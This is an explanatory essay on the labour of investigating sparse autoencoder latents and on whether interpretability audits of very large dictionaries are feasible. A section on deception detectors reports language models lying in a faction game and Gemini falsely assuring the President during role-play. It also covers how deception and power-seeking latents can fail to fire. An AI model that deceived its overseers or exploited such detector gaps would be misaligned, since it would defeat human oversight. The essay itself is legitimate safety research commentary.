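# The labour of investigating sparse autoencoder latents, and whether dictionaries of millions can be audited

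## Dictionary latents and the argument that they cannot all be checked by hand

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers call the set a dictionary and each entry a latent (many papers say "feature"). Ideally each latent stands for something a person could name, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge or a bug in a computer program. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It is still in use. In June 2026, *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

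One hoped-for use of dictionaries is the safety audit, in which an auditor would establish what each latent in a model's dictionary does and report whether any of them points to deception, sabotage or some other hazard. This would take a great deal of work, because dictionaries can hold tens of millions of latents. Researchers have studied a few of these closely, and the rest have at most a short description, usually written by another language model.

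### From activations to latents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. This list forms a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In some parts of the model, each entry is the output of a single neuron, so an obvious way to study the model is to record what each neuron responds to, one at a time.

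This plan mostly fails because polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input, are common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a person learns very little from knowing that it is active. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, and that attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) are no better as units.

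The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but this usually causes little interference because most concepts are absent from most text. A passage of Korean, for example, is seldom also an HTTP request. If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to look for directions, and there will be more of them than there are neurons.

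A sparse autoencoder searches for those directions. It approximates each activation vector like this:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector at one token, and b is a baseline vector that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a vector of length one that gives the direction of latent i. The latent's activation, fᵢ(x), is the amount of dᵢ in the sum at this token. It is zero or positive, and researchers say the latent "fires" when it is above zero. The sign Σᵢ means "add up over all the latents". The sum only approximates x, so the dictionary never captures all of the model's activity.

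The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes each latent's activation by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, reconstructs x by multiplying each direction by its activation and adding up the results. Training penalises both the distance between x and its reconstruction and the total size of the activations. The second penalty drives most activations to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active at a given token.

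A single ordinary word can activate several latents with related meanings. For the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent is one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. It is followed by a latent for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

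A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations, with no list of concepts to look for, so its latents are numbered but not named, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. A sparse autoencoder does the decomposing, and the labour discussed here is all in the other two steps.

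### What a researcher sees, and what a label leaves out

Bricken and colleagues built an interface with a page of basic evidence for every latent. Each page shows passages on which the latent fires most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted, followed by passages on which it fires more weakly. It also lists the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. A latent that responds to DNA sequences promotes strings like AGT and GCC, which is reassuring because the autoencoder was not trained on the model's outputs. The page also shows the effect of ablation, which means setting the latent's activation to zero and checking which of the model's predictions get worse. Steering is the opposite intervention: a researcher forces the activation high and watches what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the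 model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Weaker activations are easy to skip when checking a latent, but they matter. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones also include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name because, by Templeton and colleagues' own scoring, the typical passage on which the latent fires has nothing to do with the bridge. The post also says that the name fits fewer than a tenth of the latent's activations, a figure estimated by eye from a graph. Templeton and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and they note that the strongest ones do most to change the model's behaviour. This is a fair defence of the name as a summary, but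 it is less reassuring to an auditor, who would be signing off on the whole range of activations.

An interpretation of a latent can fail on specificity, which is how often the supposed concept is present when the latent fires, or on sensitivity, which is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. A page of examples gives some evidence of specificity but almost none of sensitivity, because it contains only text on which the latent fired. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found sensitivity harder to measure. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to track a concept does not fire on some instances because a more specialised latent fires instead. The first latent's failure to fire is then no evidence that the concept is missing from the model's activity.

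A label is a short description of a latent, which a language model usually writes after reading a few dozen examples. A deep dive tests when the latent fires, when it fails to fire and what it causes, across its whole activation range. A latent that Templeton and colleagues found in their smallest dictionary illustrates the difference. It fired on a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for "right". From that example, "typos in Python code" would be a sensible label.

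Labelling this latent a typo detector would be wrong. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, where nothing is misspelled. "Errors in code" was then the best label, but these tests showed only what activates the latent, so the researchers also tested how it affects the model's output. When they forced the activation high while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. They say they have not shown that the latent covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other latents are also involved.

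In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any description of a latent as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. The evidence is weak if the description rests only on selected examples of the latent firing. It is moderate if the description correctly predicts activations on text not used to write it, including text where the latent should not fire. Stronger evidence requires deliberate counterexamples and near misses, and proof that the description distinguishes the latent from similar ones. Most latents in most dictionaries have only a weakly supported label, or none.

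### The argument in four premises

Put the cost of a deep dive next to the size of a dictionary and a pessimistic argument almost writes itself:

1. A rigorous investigation of one latent takes hours or more.
2. Dictionaries hold millions of latents.
3. A safety audit needs every latent examined to that standard.
4. No cheaper procedure gives the same assurance.

Therefore nobody can carry out such an audit by hand.

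Parts of this argument are common in the literature. Templeton and colleagues write that their dictionaries contain "too many features to inspect exhaustively". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call it infeasible to interpret each latent manually. Both remarks are about labour, which is only half of the argument.

The first two premises are about quantities, so timing the work and counting the latents could in principle settle them. The time per latent, however, depends on the task. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts sorted latents by whether and how their machine-written labels were wrong. Each spent about two hours on between 138 and 168 latents, or less than a minute per latent, which is enough only for an informed glance. Bricken and colleagues' investigation of one Arabic-script latent was much more involved,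 with statistical tests, ablations and a comparison against a second model.

The number of latents in a dictionary has tended to grow. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) notes that dictionaries now run to millions of latents and may still miss important structure, possibly because models contain a huge number of very rare features. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which is called feature splitting. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

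Neither number needs to be exact. Even if the estimate of hours were ten times too high, auditing tens of millions of latents by hand would still be impractical. An error that large might matter for a small dictionary, and plenty of research uses dictionaries of about 16,000 latents.

People disagree about the other two premises. The claim that an audit must examine every latent looks excessive, since a safety auditor would have little reason to spend a day on each of those hundred latents for "the". Templeton and colleagues instead ran prompts about topics of concern and looked at which latents fired, and so found latents for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. Some researchers would go further and drop the complete inventory as a goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a turn towards testable tasks that bear on the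 safety of today's models, and such a task may need a handful of latents or none. Defenders of the premise can reply that a targeted search finds what the searcher thought to look for, while an audit is supposed to cover hazards nobody thought of. They can add that a dull label is weak evidence that a latent can be ignored.

Automation could undermine the last premise. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a label for each latent from 40 short passages, at an estimated cost of $200 per million latents. The argument would fail if those labels gave as much assurance as an in-depth investigation, but there is good reason to think they do not. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports on a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" that does not fire on the French for "living room", an exception that the label gives no sign of.

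More worryingly, interpretations can fail even for latents that researchers have picked out as important. Several earlier studies had identified "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected candidates in the same way and tested them in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. When they inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They then took 248 of the candidates that had passed this test and had a language model write counterexamples, which were either text without reasoning that should activate the latent or paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 held up as a reasoning latent.

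This casts doubt on the labels, but it does not straightforwardly support the premise that no less laborious method will do, because a language model did much of the work of refuting them. Ma and colleagues report about two hours of machine time for each batch of up to 20 latents, or roughly six minutes per latent in a full batch, for a test much harsher than reading examples. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, go further with a system that proposes competing explanations of a latent, tests them on prompts designed for the purpose, and revises them. They find that it improves on labels written in one pass. That is a low bar, though, and showing that a latent does not track reasoning is easier than establishing everything it does.

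Bricken and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, when they were studying a model with a single layer. They wrote that even if sparse autoencoders fully solved superposition, at least one other fundamental barrier would remain, which is scaling up the analysis. They named automated interpretability as one way past it but added that "delegating the understanding of AI to AI may not be fully satisfying". They did not explain why, but in an audit, people who doubt whether an AI system can be trusted would have some of the same doubt about a report written by another such system. Bricken and colleagues also hoped that dictionaries might have larger-scale structure, so that nobody would need to understand a model one latent at a time.

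## What a thorough investigation of one latent must show

Before Bricken and colleagues called a latent an Arabic-script latent, they did a good deal more than read examples. For this latent and three others they tried to establish five claims, which together make a usable definition of a deep dive:

1. Specificity: when the latent fires, the concept is usually present. This takes a way of recognising the concept, and examples from the whole activation range.
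2. Sensitivity: when the concept is present, the latent usually fires. This takes a large body of text in which the concept has an independent marker, so that the latent's silences show up.
3. Downstream effect: the latent changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept. This takes ablation and forced activation.
4. Not a neuron: no single neuron does the same job. This takes a comparison with every neuron in the layer.
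5. Recurrence, which they call universality: the same method finds a similar latent in a different model. This takes a second model, a second dictionary and a search through it.

The model was tiny, with a single layer and 512 neurons in the part under study, and the dictionary had 4,096 latents. The Arabic-script latent is labelled A/1/3450, meaning model A, dictionary 1, latent 3450. It fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share the script.

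### The Arabic-script latent, task by task

The researchers began by writing a program to recognise Arabic script, since they wanted to score tens of millions of tokens and nobody could do that by eye. The program gives a string of text s the score

log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) )

which measures how much likelier the string is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. By Bayes' rule this equals log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ), so the program needs only the probability that the string is Arabic and the overall frequency of Arabic. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in a few blocks of their own. A string made entirely of those characters therefore gets a probability of 1, and a string containing any other character gets 10⁻¹⁰. If Arabic is about 0.13 percent of the data, the two kinds of string score roughly 6.6 and −16 in natural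 logarithms, with almost nothing in between.

Even this test was complicated, because the model's tokenizer often splits a single Arabic character into two tokens. The researchers sampled occurrences of these fragments and counted how often each one belonged to Arabic text.

The test can measure specificity at every activation level. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. The Arabic share is 25 percent when the latent is barely active and 98 percent when its activation is above 5. Even 25 percent is nearly 200 times the base rate, so weak activations carry information, but treating a very weak activation as proof of Arabic would be wrong three times out of four.

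The evidence on sensitivity was less clear. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the test was 0.74. A correlation mixes specificity with sensitivity, so this figure does not measure what fraction of Arabic tokens the latent misses. It does miss some, including five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") in a random sample. A different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Another latent covers the first half of characters that the model reads as two tokens.

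A latent could pass all of this and still reflect a pattern in the text that the rest of the model never uses. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues first multiplied the latent's direction through the model's output weights to estimate how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The estimated effect was near zero for most of the vocabulary and well above zero for a small, separate cluster of Arabic characters and fragments.

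That estimate could mislead if, for example, the latent were active only where something else already ruled those tokens out. So they also ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, from the activation vector at every token. Predictions of Arabic text got worse, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation shared with other scripts. Finally, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and sampled a continuation to check whether the text fitted their interpretation.

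The comparison with neurons also took several attempts. A search of each neuron's top 20 examples found only one neuron with any Arabic, and it had a single Arabic example. The latent's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activations correlate best with those of the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone studying the model neuron by neuron would probably never have noticed that the model had anything specific to Arabic.

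To test recurrence, the researchers used a second model that differed from the first only in its random starting point. Its dictionary contained a latent whose activations correlate with the original's at 0.91. The two latents' estimated effects on the vocabulary correlate at only 0.23, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to noise among the many tokens that neither latent mainly helps predict. The Arabic latent also has a closer match than is typical, since the median latent's best match in the second dictionary correlates at 0.72.

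### Why Arabic script was an easy case

Bricken and colleagues say openly that their four latents are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Each concept corresponds to a known set of characters, so a short program can recognise it. They mention text about fantasy games as a context for which such a program would be hard to write. Even among the four, the tests worked unevenly:

| Latent | Correlation with the computable test | Best match in the second model |
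|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data using 64 letters, digits and symbols. The test for it models a string as random draws from those 64 characters, and Bricken and colleagues think its correlation with the latent is low mostly because this model is too broad. Hexadecimal numbers pass the test, although a different latent handles them. The DNA test is too narrow and rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. The researchers read a sample of cases where the DNA test and the DNA latent disagreed, and the latent was right in all but two. A poor correlation may therefore come from a flaw in the latent or in the test, and someone has to read the disagreements to find out which.

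The dictionary has three latents for base64. One responds mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third follows no obvious rule. One clue was that the third responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded its strongest examples and found readable text, which they did not find for the other two latents. "Base64" would be a fair label for all three, and even a perfect test for base64 would not have revealed this difference.

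### When no program can recognise the concept

With Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, Templeton and colleagues cut the list to specificity and downstream effect. They say the computable tests do not carry over to more abstract latents, so they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, from 0 if the description had nothing to do with the text to 3 if it fitted the highlighted words cleanly. They gave sensitivity only a basic check, finding that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

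A fuller check gave much worse results. For *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) had Claude rate how relevant each of the four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test, even in about 20 million tokens. The other three latents (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions) did not fire on most of the snippets where their concept was present. The brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about the growth of nerve fibres that Claude had rated 10 out of 10 for relevance. Turner and colleagues suggest that several latents together represent a broad topic, though they could not explain all the failures to fire this way.

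In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test a latent without naming its concept. They show a language model 15 passages on which the latent fires, ask for ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages make it fire. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the failures were real, rating 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its true examples, close to the 83 percent for passages that had activated it.

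This method is efficient and clever, but an auditor would need something different. It measures whether a latent fires on text like the text it already fires on. A latent that responded to one narrow kind of lie could get a perfect score while missing every other kind. The method also needs many examples. In a dictionary of a million latents, its filters excluded 79 percent because they either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened.

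It is not obvious how anyone could supply the missing test for "deception". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Their argument covers detectors of any kind, so it also applies to a latent that an auditor uses to detect deception.

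It can be hard to tell whether a model is misleading someone strategically or by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice misleads Alice, but it may only be producing a trained response, with no aim of making her believe anything. Role-play creates another difficulty. In a test scenario that cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent guarding secret documents, the model falsely assured the President that they were safe and added stage directions about its own posture. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was in the situation. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was so hard to convince otherwise that they think its belief had changed. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

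One shortcut is to test a deception latent on cases where a model writes down its intention to deceive before acting on it. Smith and colleagues accept that this usually makes the label clear. But a latent that passed this test might only be responding to text about deception, and could fail to activate when a model deceived without writing out its plan. Templeton and colleagues make a related point about their own safety-relevant latents, that knowing about lies is different from lying.

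*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested 38 models in a game that rewards players for lying about their faction. All 38 lied, but latents with machine-written labels about deception seldom fired. The paper treats this as a failure of the labels, which may well be right. But a model that lies in such a game may be playing along, in which case a latent that tracked only strategic deception should not have fired. Until someone settles whether the game involves real deception, the result cannot give a firm figure for the latents' sensitivity.

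"Power-seeking" has much the same problem. An AI agent that acquires extra permissions might be seeking power, or might be doing what a vaguely worded task seemed to require. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to see whether the model's behaviour follows its apparent beliefs, so each labelled example requires a small investigation. The Arabic test took some effort to set up, but then labelled 40 million tokens with almost no further work. Investigating a safety-relevant latent should therefore take considerably more work than investigating one for Arabic script, and the latents an auditor most wants to be certain about are likely to be among the most laborious.

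### An older standard from a vision model

Before language-model dictionaries existed, researchers set a demanding standard for investigating single units when they studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves at particular orientations. They wanted to show causality (the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves), generality (they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and brightnesses) and purity (they have no meaningful second function).

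For one of these neurons, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. The images came from every part of the activation range, including where the neuron did not fire. The categories separated cleanly by activation. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's activity when weighted by how strongly it fired, which the team considered a conservative count.

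The hand labels were also imperfect. After hundreds of images, the researcher began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Closer analysis of what excited the neuron showed that some images he had marked as having no curve contained subtle ones.

Purity is close to specificity over the whole activation range. Generality, which the team tested by drawing artificial curves of varied radius and orientation, is close to sensitivity. Causality has no counterpart among the five claims, because it concerns what makes the unit fire, whereas a downstream effect concerns what happens afterwards. To test causality, the team generated images that would make the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and these always showed curves. They also traced what in real images had excited one of the neurons, and again found curves. Such tests can rule out that a unit is responding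 to something that merely accompanies the concept, which Bricken and colleagues' correlations cannot do. That hardly matters for Arabic script, since it is hard to think of anything accompanying it that would fool the test, but it matters a great deal for abstract concepts. Ma and colleagues, for example, found that inserting a few words activated supposed reasoning latents. It would therefore be worth adding causality to an auditor's list.

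Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Curve Circuits*. They worked out from the network's weights how it computes curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than any of the five claims provides, but curves, like Arabic letters, are far easier to specify exactly than a concept such as deception.

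### Which claims an audit could drop

An investigation of one latent can omit the comparison with neurons. Bricken and colleagues needed it to show that dictionaries find something that is hard to see in individual neurons, but an auditor who already has a dictionary does not have to prove this again for each latent. The comparison is also easy to do in bulk. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of latents with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82 percent of those latents the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower.

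Recurrence can also be dropped as a requirement, because an audit concerns one model and does not depend on whether a similar latent exists in another. Even within a single model, recurrence is a hard test to pass. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared across seeds.

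It may still be worth recording which latents recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that recurring latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones individually have little effect and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in text. An auditor might reasonably spend less time on them, though a latent with a small average effect could still have a large effect in the few cases that matter for safety.

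A latent's downstream effect is harder to leave out of an investigation. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is close to linear, so the weights alone give a good first estimate, but larger models have many layers of further processing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that evidence about when a latent fires does not establish what it contributes, and cites earlier findings that the effects of steering can vary with the input and sometimes push the model the wrong way. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts latents by whether they mainly reflect the input or mainly affect the output, which would make little sense if one could be inferred from the other. Any claim about what a latent makes the model do therefore needs experiments. An auditor who only wanted to use the latent as an alarm for deception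 could skip them, because a reliable by-product of deception would be enough.

That leaves specificity and sensitivity. Bricken and colleagues put more effort into specificity because their main worry was that a latent might respond to several unrelated things. In an audit, sensitivity matters at least as much, because an auditor will be tempted to treat an inactive deception latent as evidence that the model is not deceiving anyone. Dropping the neuron comparison and recurrence saves little labour, since computers already do most of that work in bulk, while specificity and sensitivity depend on somebody deciding whether the concept is really there.

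## How many hours an investigation takes

Nobody seems to have published how many hours a detailed investigation of one latent took. Bricken and colleagues describe every test they ran on the Arabic-script latent but give no times. Dividing their total effort by four latents would be misleading, because much of it went into tools. According to their statement of contributions, Brian Chen built the interface that displayed the examples, Adly Templeton built the system for ablating latents, and Chris Olah developed the activation plots. They also name seven people who took part in a push to analyse many latents in detail, but don't say how long it lasted.

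In older research on vision models, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *Zoom In* that "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" convinced them that most neurons are understandable. That figure covers a whole research programme, and they do not say how the hours divide between neurons. They add that some of their methods take much more effort for abstract concepts. For example, testing a dog-head detector with artificial images requires a three-dimensional model of a dog's head.

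The time a detailed investigation takes therefore has to be estimated from evidence about related tasks, and the best evidence is about a much quicker task.

### What an expert can do in a minute

*DECODE* describes an interface for checking machine-written labels. Three experts tried it on a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. For each latent, they could see 20 passages, chosen to include both weak and strong activations. They could also see labels from three language models, with automatic scores for how well each label predicted where the latent fires.

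The experts first looked at pairs of similar latents and decided whether each pair divided a single concept arbitrarily. They then judged whether the labels for single latents fitted the passages. Finally, where the labels did not fit, they decided whether the labels had missed a surface pattern (such as a shared word ending), had missed a context (such as a topic), or had nothing to describe because the latent was "noisy", meaning that it followed no coherent pattern.

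| Expert | Stage 1: pairs | Stage 2: do the labels fit? | Stage 3: what went wrong? | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 in 49 min (0.83 each) | 45 in 42 min (0.93) | 34 in 36 min (1.06) | 138 in 127 min |
| Second | 79 in 42 min (0.53) | 36 in 27 min (0.75) | 52 in 43 min (0.83) | 167 in 112 min |
| Third | 59 in 28 min (0.47) | 48 in 38 min (0.79) | 61 in 66 min (1.08) | 168 in 132 min |

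All three experts slowed down from one stage to the next. The time per judgement also slightly understates the time per latent, because a latent could need two or three judgements before it reached a final category. The experts assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 latents by hand, taking an average of 1.2 to 1.4 minutes for each.

To check these judgements, one of the people who built the interface reviewed the 233 latents that at least one expert had settled. He and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, categorised each latent independently, and he then chose the final category after reading the model's reasons. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per latent.

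The comparison uses macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with 1 as a perfect score. F1 combines the fraction of the expert's picks for a category that were correct with the fraction of the category's members that the expert found. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. These middling scores probably understate how well the experts did. The two rarest categories had only 16 and 11 members among the 233 latents but count as much as the common ones, so a few mistakes in them lower the average a lot. The reference answers are also one person's reading, and some latents are ambiguous enough that competent people could disagree about them.

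A classifier then extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the dictionary, but these propagated labels scored much worse, between 0.23 and 0.29. This test was also hard, because the reference set consists of latents that experts had inspected, and the interface deliberately sends them ambiguous ones. The classifier presumably does better on easy cases, but nearly all of the dictionary-wide results depend on it. By the three experts' counts, the labels explain 45 to 51 percent of the latents well, and most of the others are noisy. The first expert's count of 8,403 well-explained latents started from 41 that the expert had judged by hand. The three counts are reassuringly close, although the classifiers all used the same statistics about each latent and could share the same errors.

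A minute of expert attention still helped identify noisy latents. A rule that used only automatic scores passed 58 percent of them as well explained and correctly identified 10 percent. The experts, with their classifiers, identified 67 to 87 percent. They also rejected more of the good labels, so over all five categories they scored only slightly higher than the rule, at 0.37 to 0.41 against 0.36. An auditor should prefer the experts' kind of mistake, since wrongly rejecting a label creates some extra work, while wrongly accepting one could hide a hazard.

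The experts caught some things that would have been hard to find any other way. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and a similar latent fired on "state". The label for the "state" latent was accurate, and only someone who read the two side by side would notice that the first latent covered every "sta" word except "state", for reasons unrelated to meaning.

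Other cases show how little an expert can check in a minute. The second expert read the suggestion "missing" for one latent, found few passages that matched it, and rejected the labels. In the third stage, the same expert noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict. The third expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a latent fired on it, but the interface did not allow this. The task also did not include measuring sensitivity or testing a latent's effect on the model's output.

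### Slower ratings, in small numbers

Several research teams have asked people to rate latents more carefully. They rarely report how long this took, but their sample sizes give some idea of the work involved.

Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's activation range into 11 intervals so that the ratings would cover all of it. One of the team, Adam Jermyn, scored intervals without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. He formed an interpretation from the examples and the promoted output tokens. He then rated his confidence in it, how well the highlighted tokens and the promoted tokens each fitted it, and how specific it was, for a maximum of 14 points. The median interval scored 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

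The team call this approach "labor intensive" and give that as the reason for the small sample. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each.

Later samples are of a similar size. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), two raters inspected 30 random latents from each of 14 dictionaries, 420 in all. Each dictionary held between about 16,000 and 49,000 latents. The raters called a latent interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and in a selection of weaker ones. In two comparisons of newer autoencoder designs, teams of raters judged 342 latents in one and 405 in the other.

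Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten most relevant latents for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for a total of as many as 1,440 inspections. A small team can therefore look at more than a thousand latents. In all of these studies, however, raters judged whether a latent has a recognisable pattern. They can answer yes without knowing how often the latent fails to activate when its concept is present, and the researchers expect some of their confident answers to be wrong.

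### A few hours for one prompt

People who want to convey how slow interpretability is often quote a figure of a few hours. It comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers draw a graph of the latents that influenced one another as a model chose a particular next word. Someone then has to read the graph, decide which latents matter, and gather similar ones into named groups. (The latents usually come from transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a component's output instead of reconstructing its activations.)

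Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) says that analysing a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Later figures are similar. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) says that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues) says that experts need hours to get from a graph to a safety-relevant insight.

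The agreement among these four sources is probably weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be. Patel and colleagues took their figures from earlier publications by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, as did Birardi and Paulo. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* attributes the two hours to a podcast from Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse latents. The numbers may well be right, since they come from people who do this work, but they read like rules of thumb, and none comes with a timing study. A beginner can take far longer. The forum post's author spent several days annotating activations by hand for one well-known prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

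These hours cover a whole circuit, which contains many latents. In the 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, annotators had grouped about 34 latents per graph on average. If such a graph takes one to two hours, the annotator spends about two to four minutes on each grouped latent. For the Dallas prompt, the human annotator kept 21 latents, which is just under six minutes each if the work took two hours. These figures overstate the time per latent, because the annotator also has to look at latents that turn out not to matter. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182 latents.

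The annotator's question is also narrower than an auditor's. The annotator only needs to know that a latent represented Texas when the model read a particular sentence, not how the latent behaves on a million others. The few-hours figure is therefore poor evidence that investigating one latent takes hours, though people could easily mistake it for that.

The estimate of hours may also be going out of date. Patel and colleagues used a language model to label and group the latents, which cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. Automatic scoring rated the model's groups as interpretable as those made by people. On arithmetic prompts, however, the model's labels were too coarse to capture structure already known to researchers.

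### Where the time goes in a deep dive

Kissane and colleagues did a few investigations modelled on the Arabic-script one, and their account of one latent illustrates how the labour divides. The latent, from a two-layer model, fires when a token that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the latent fires on the second "black", and the model becomes more likely to write "board" next. Researchers call this kind of copying induction.

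The team wrote a short program to find this pattern and compared its output with the latent's activations. The two matched closely except at the weakest activations. In a million tokens, the program found 68 places where the pattern was present but the latent was inactive, and the team checked all 68 by hand. "Board" was clearly a bad prediction in these places, often because the text gave stronger reasons to copy a different word.

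They then tried to disprove their explanation by testing two alternatives. The first was that the latent might respond to every repeated pair of tokens, whatever the second one was. They fed the model random text that repeated itself, and the latent fired only for "board". The second was that it might fire whenever the model expected "board" for any reason. To test this, they wrote sentences in which the model confidently predicts "board" without having seen the word, such as one about a student running her fingernails down a chalk-. The latent did not fire on these sentences, but it did when they put "chalkboard" earlier in the text.

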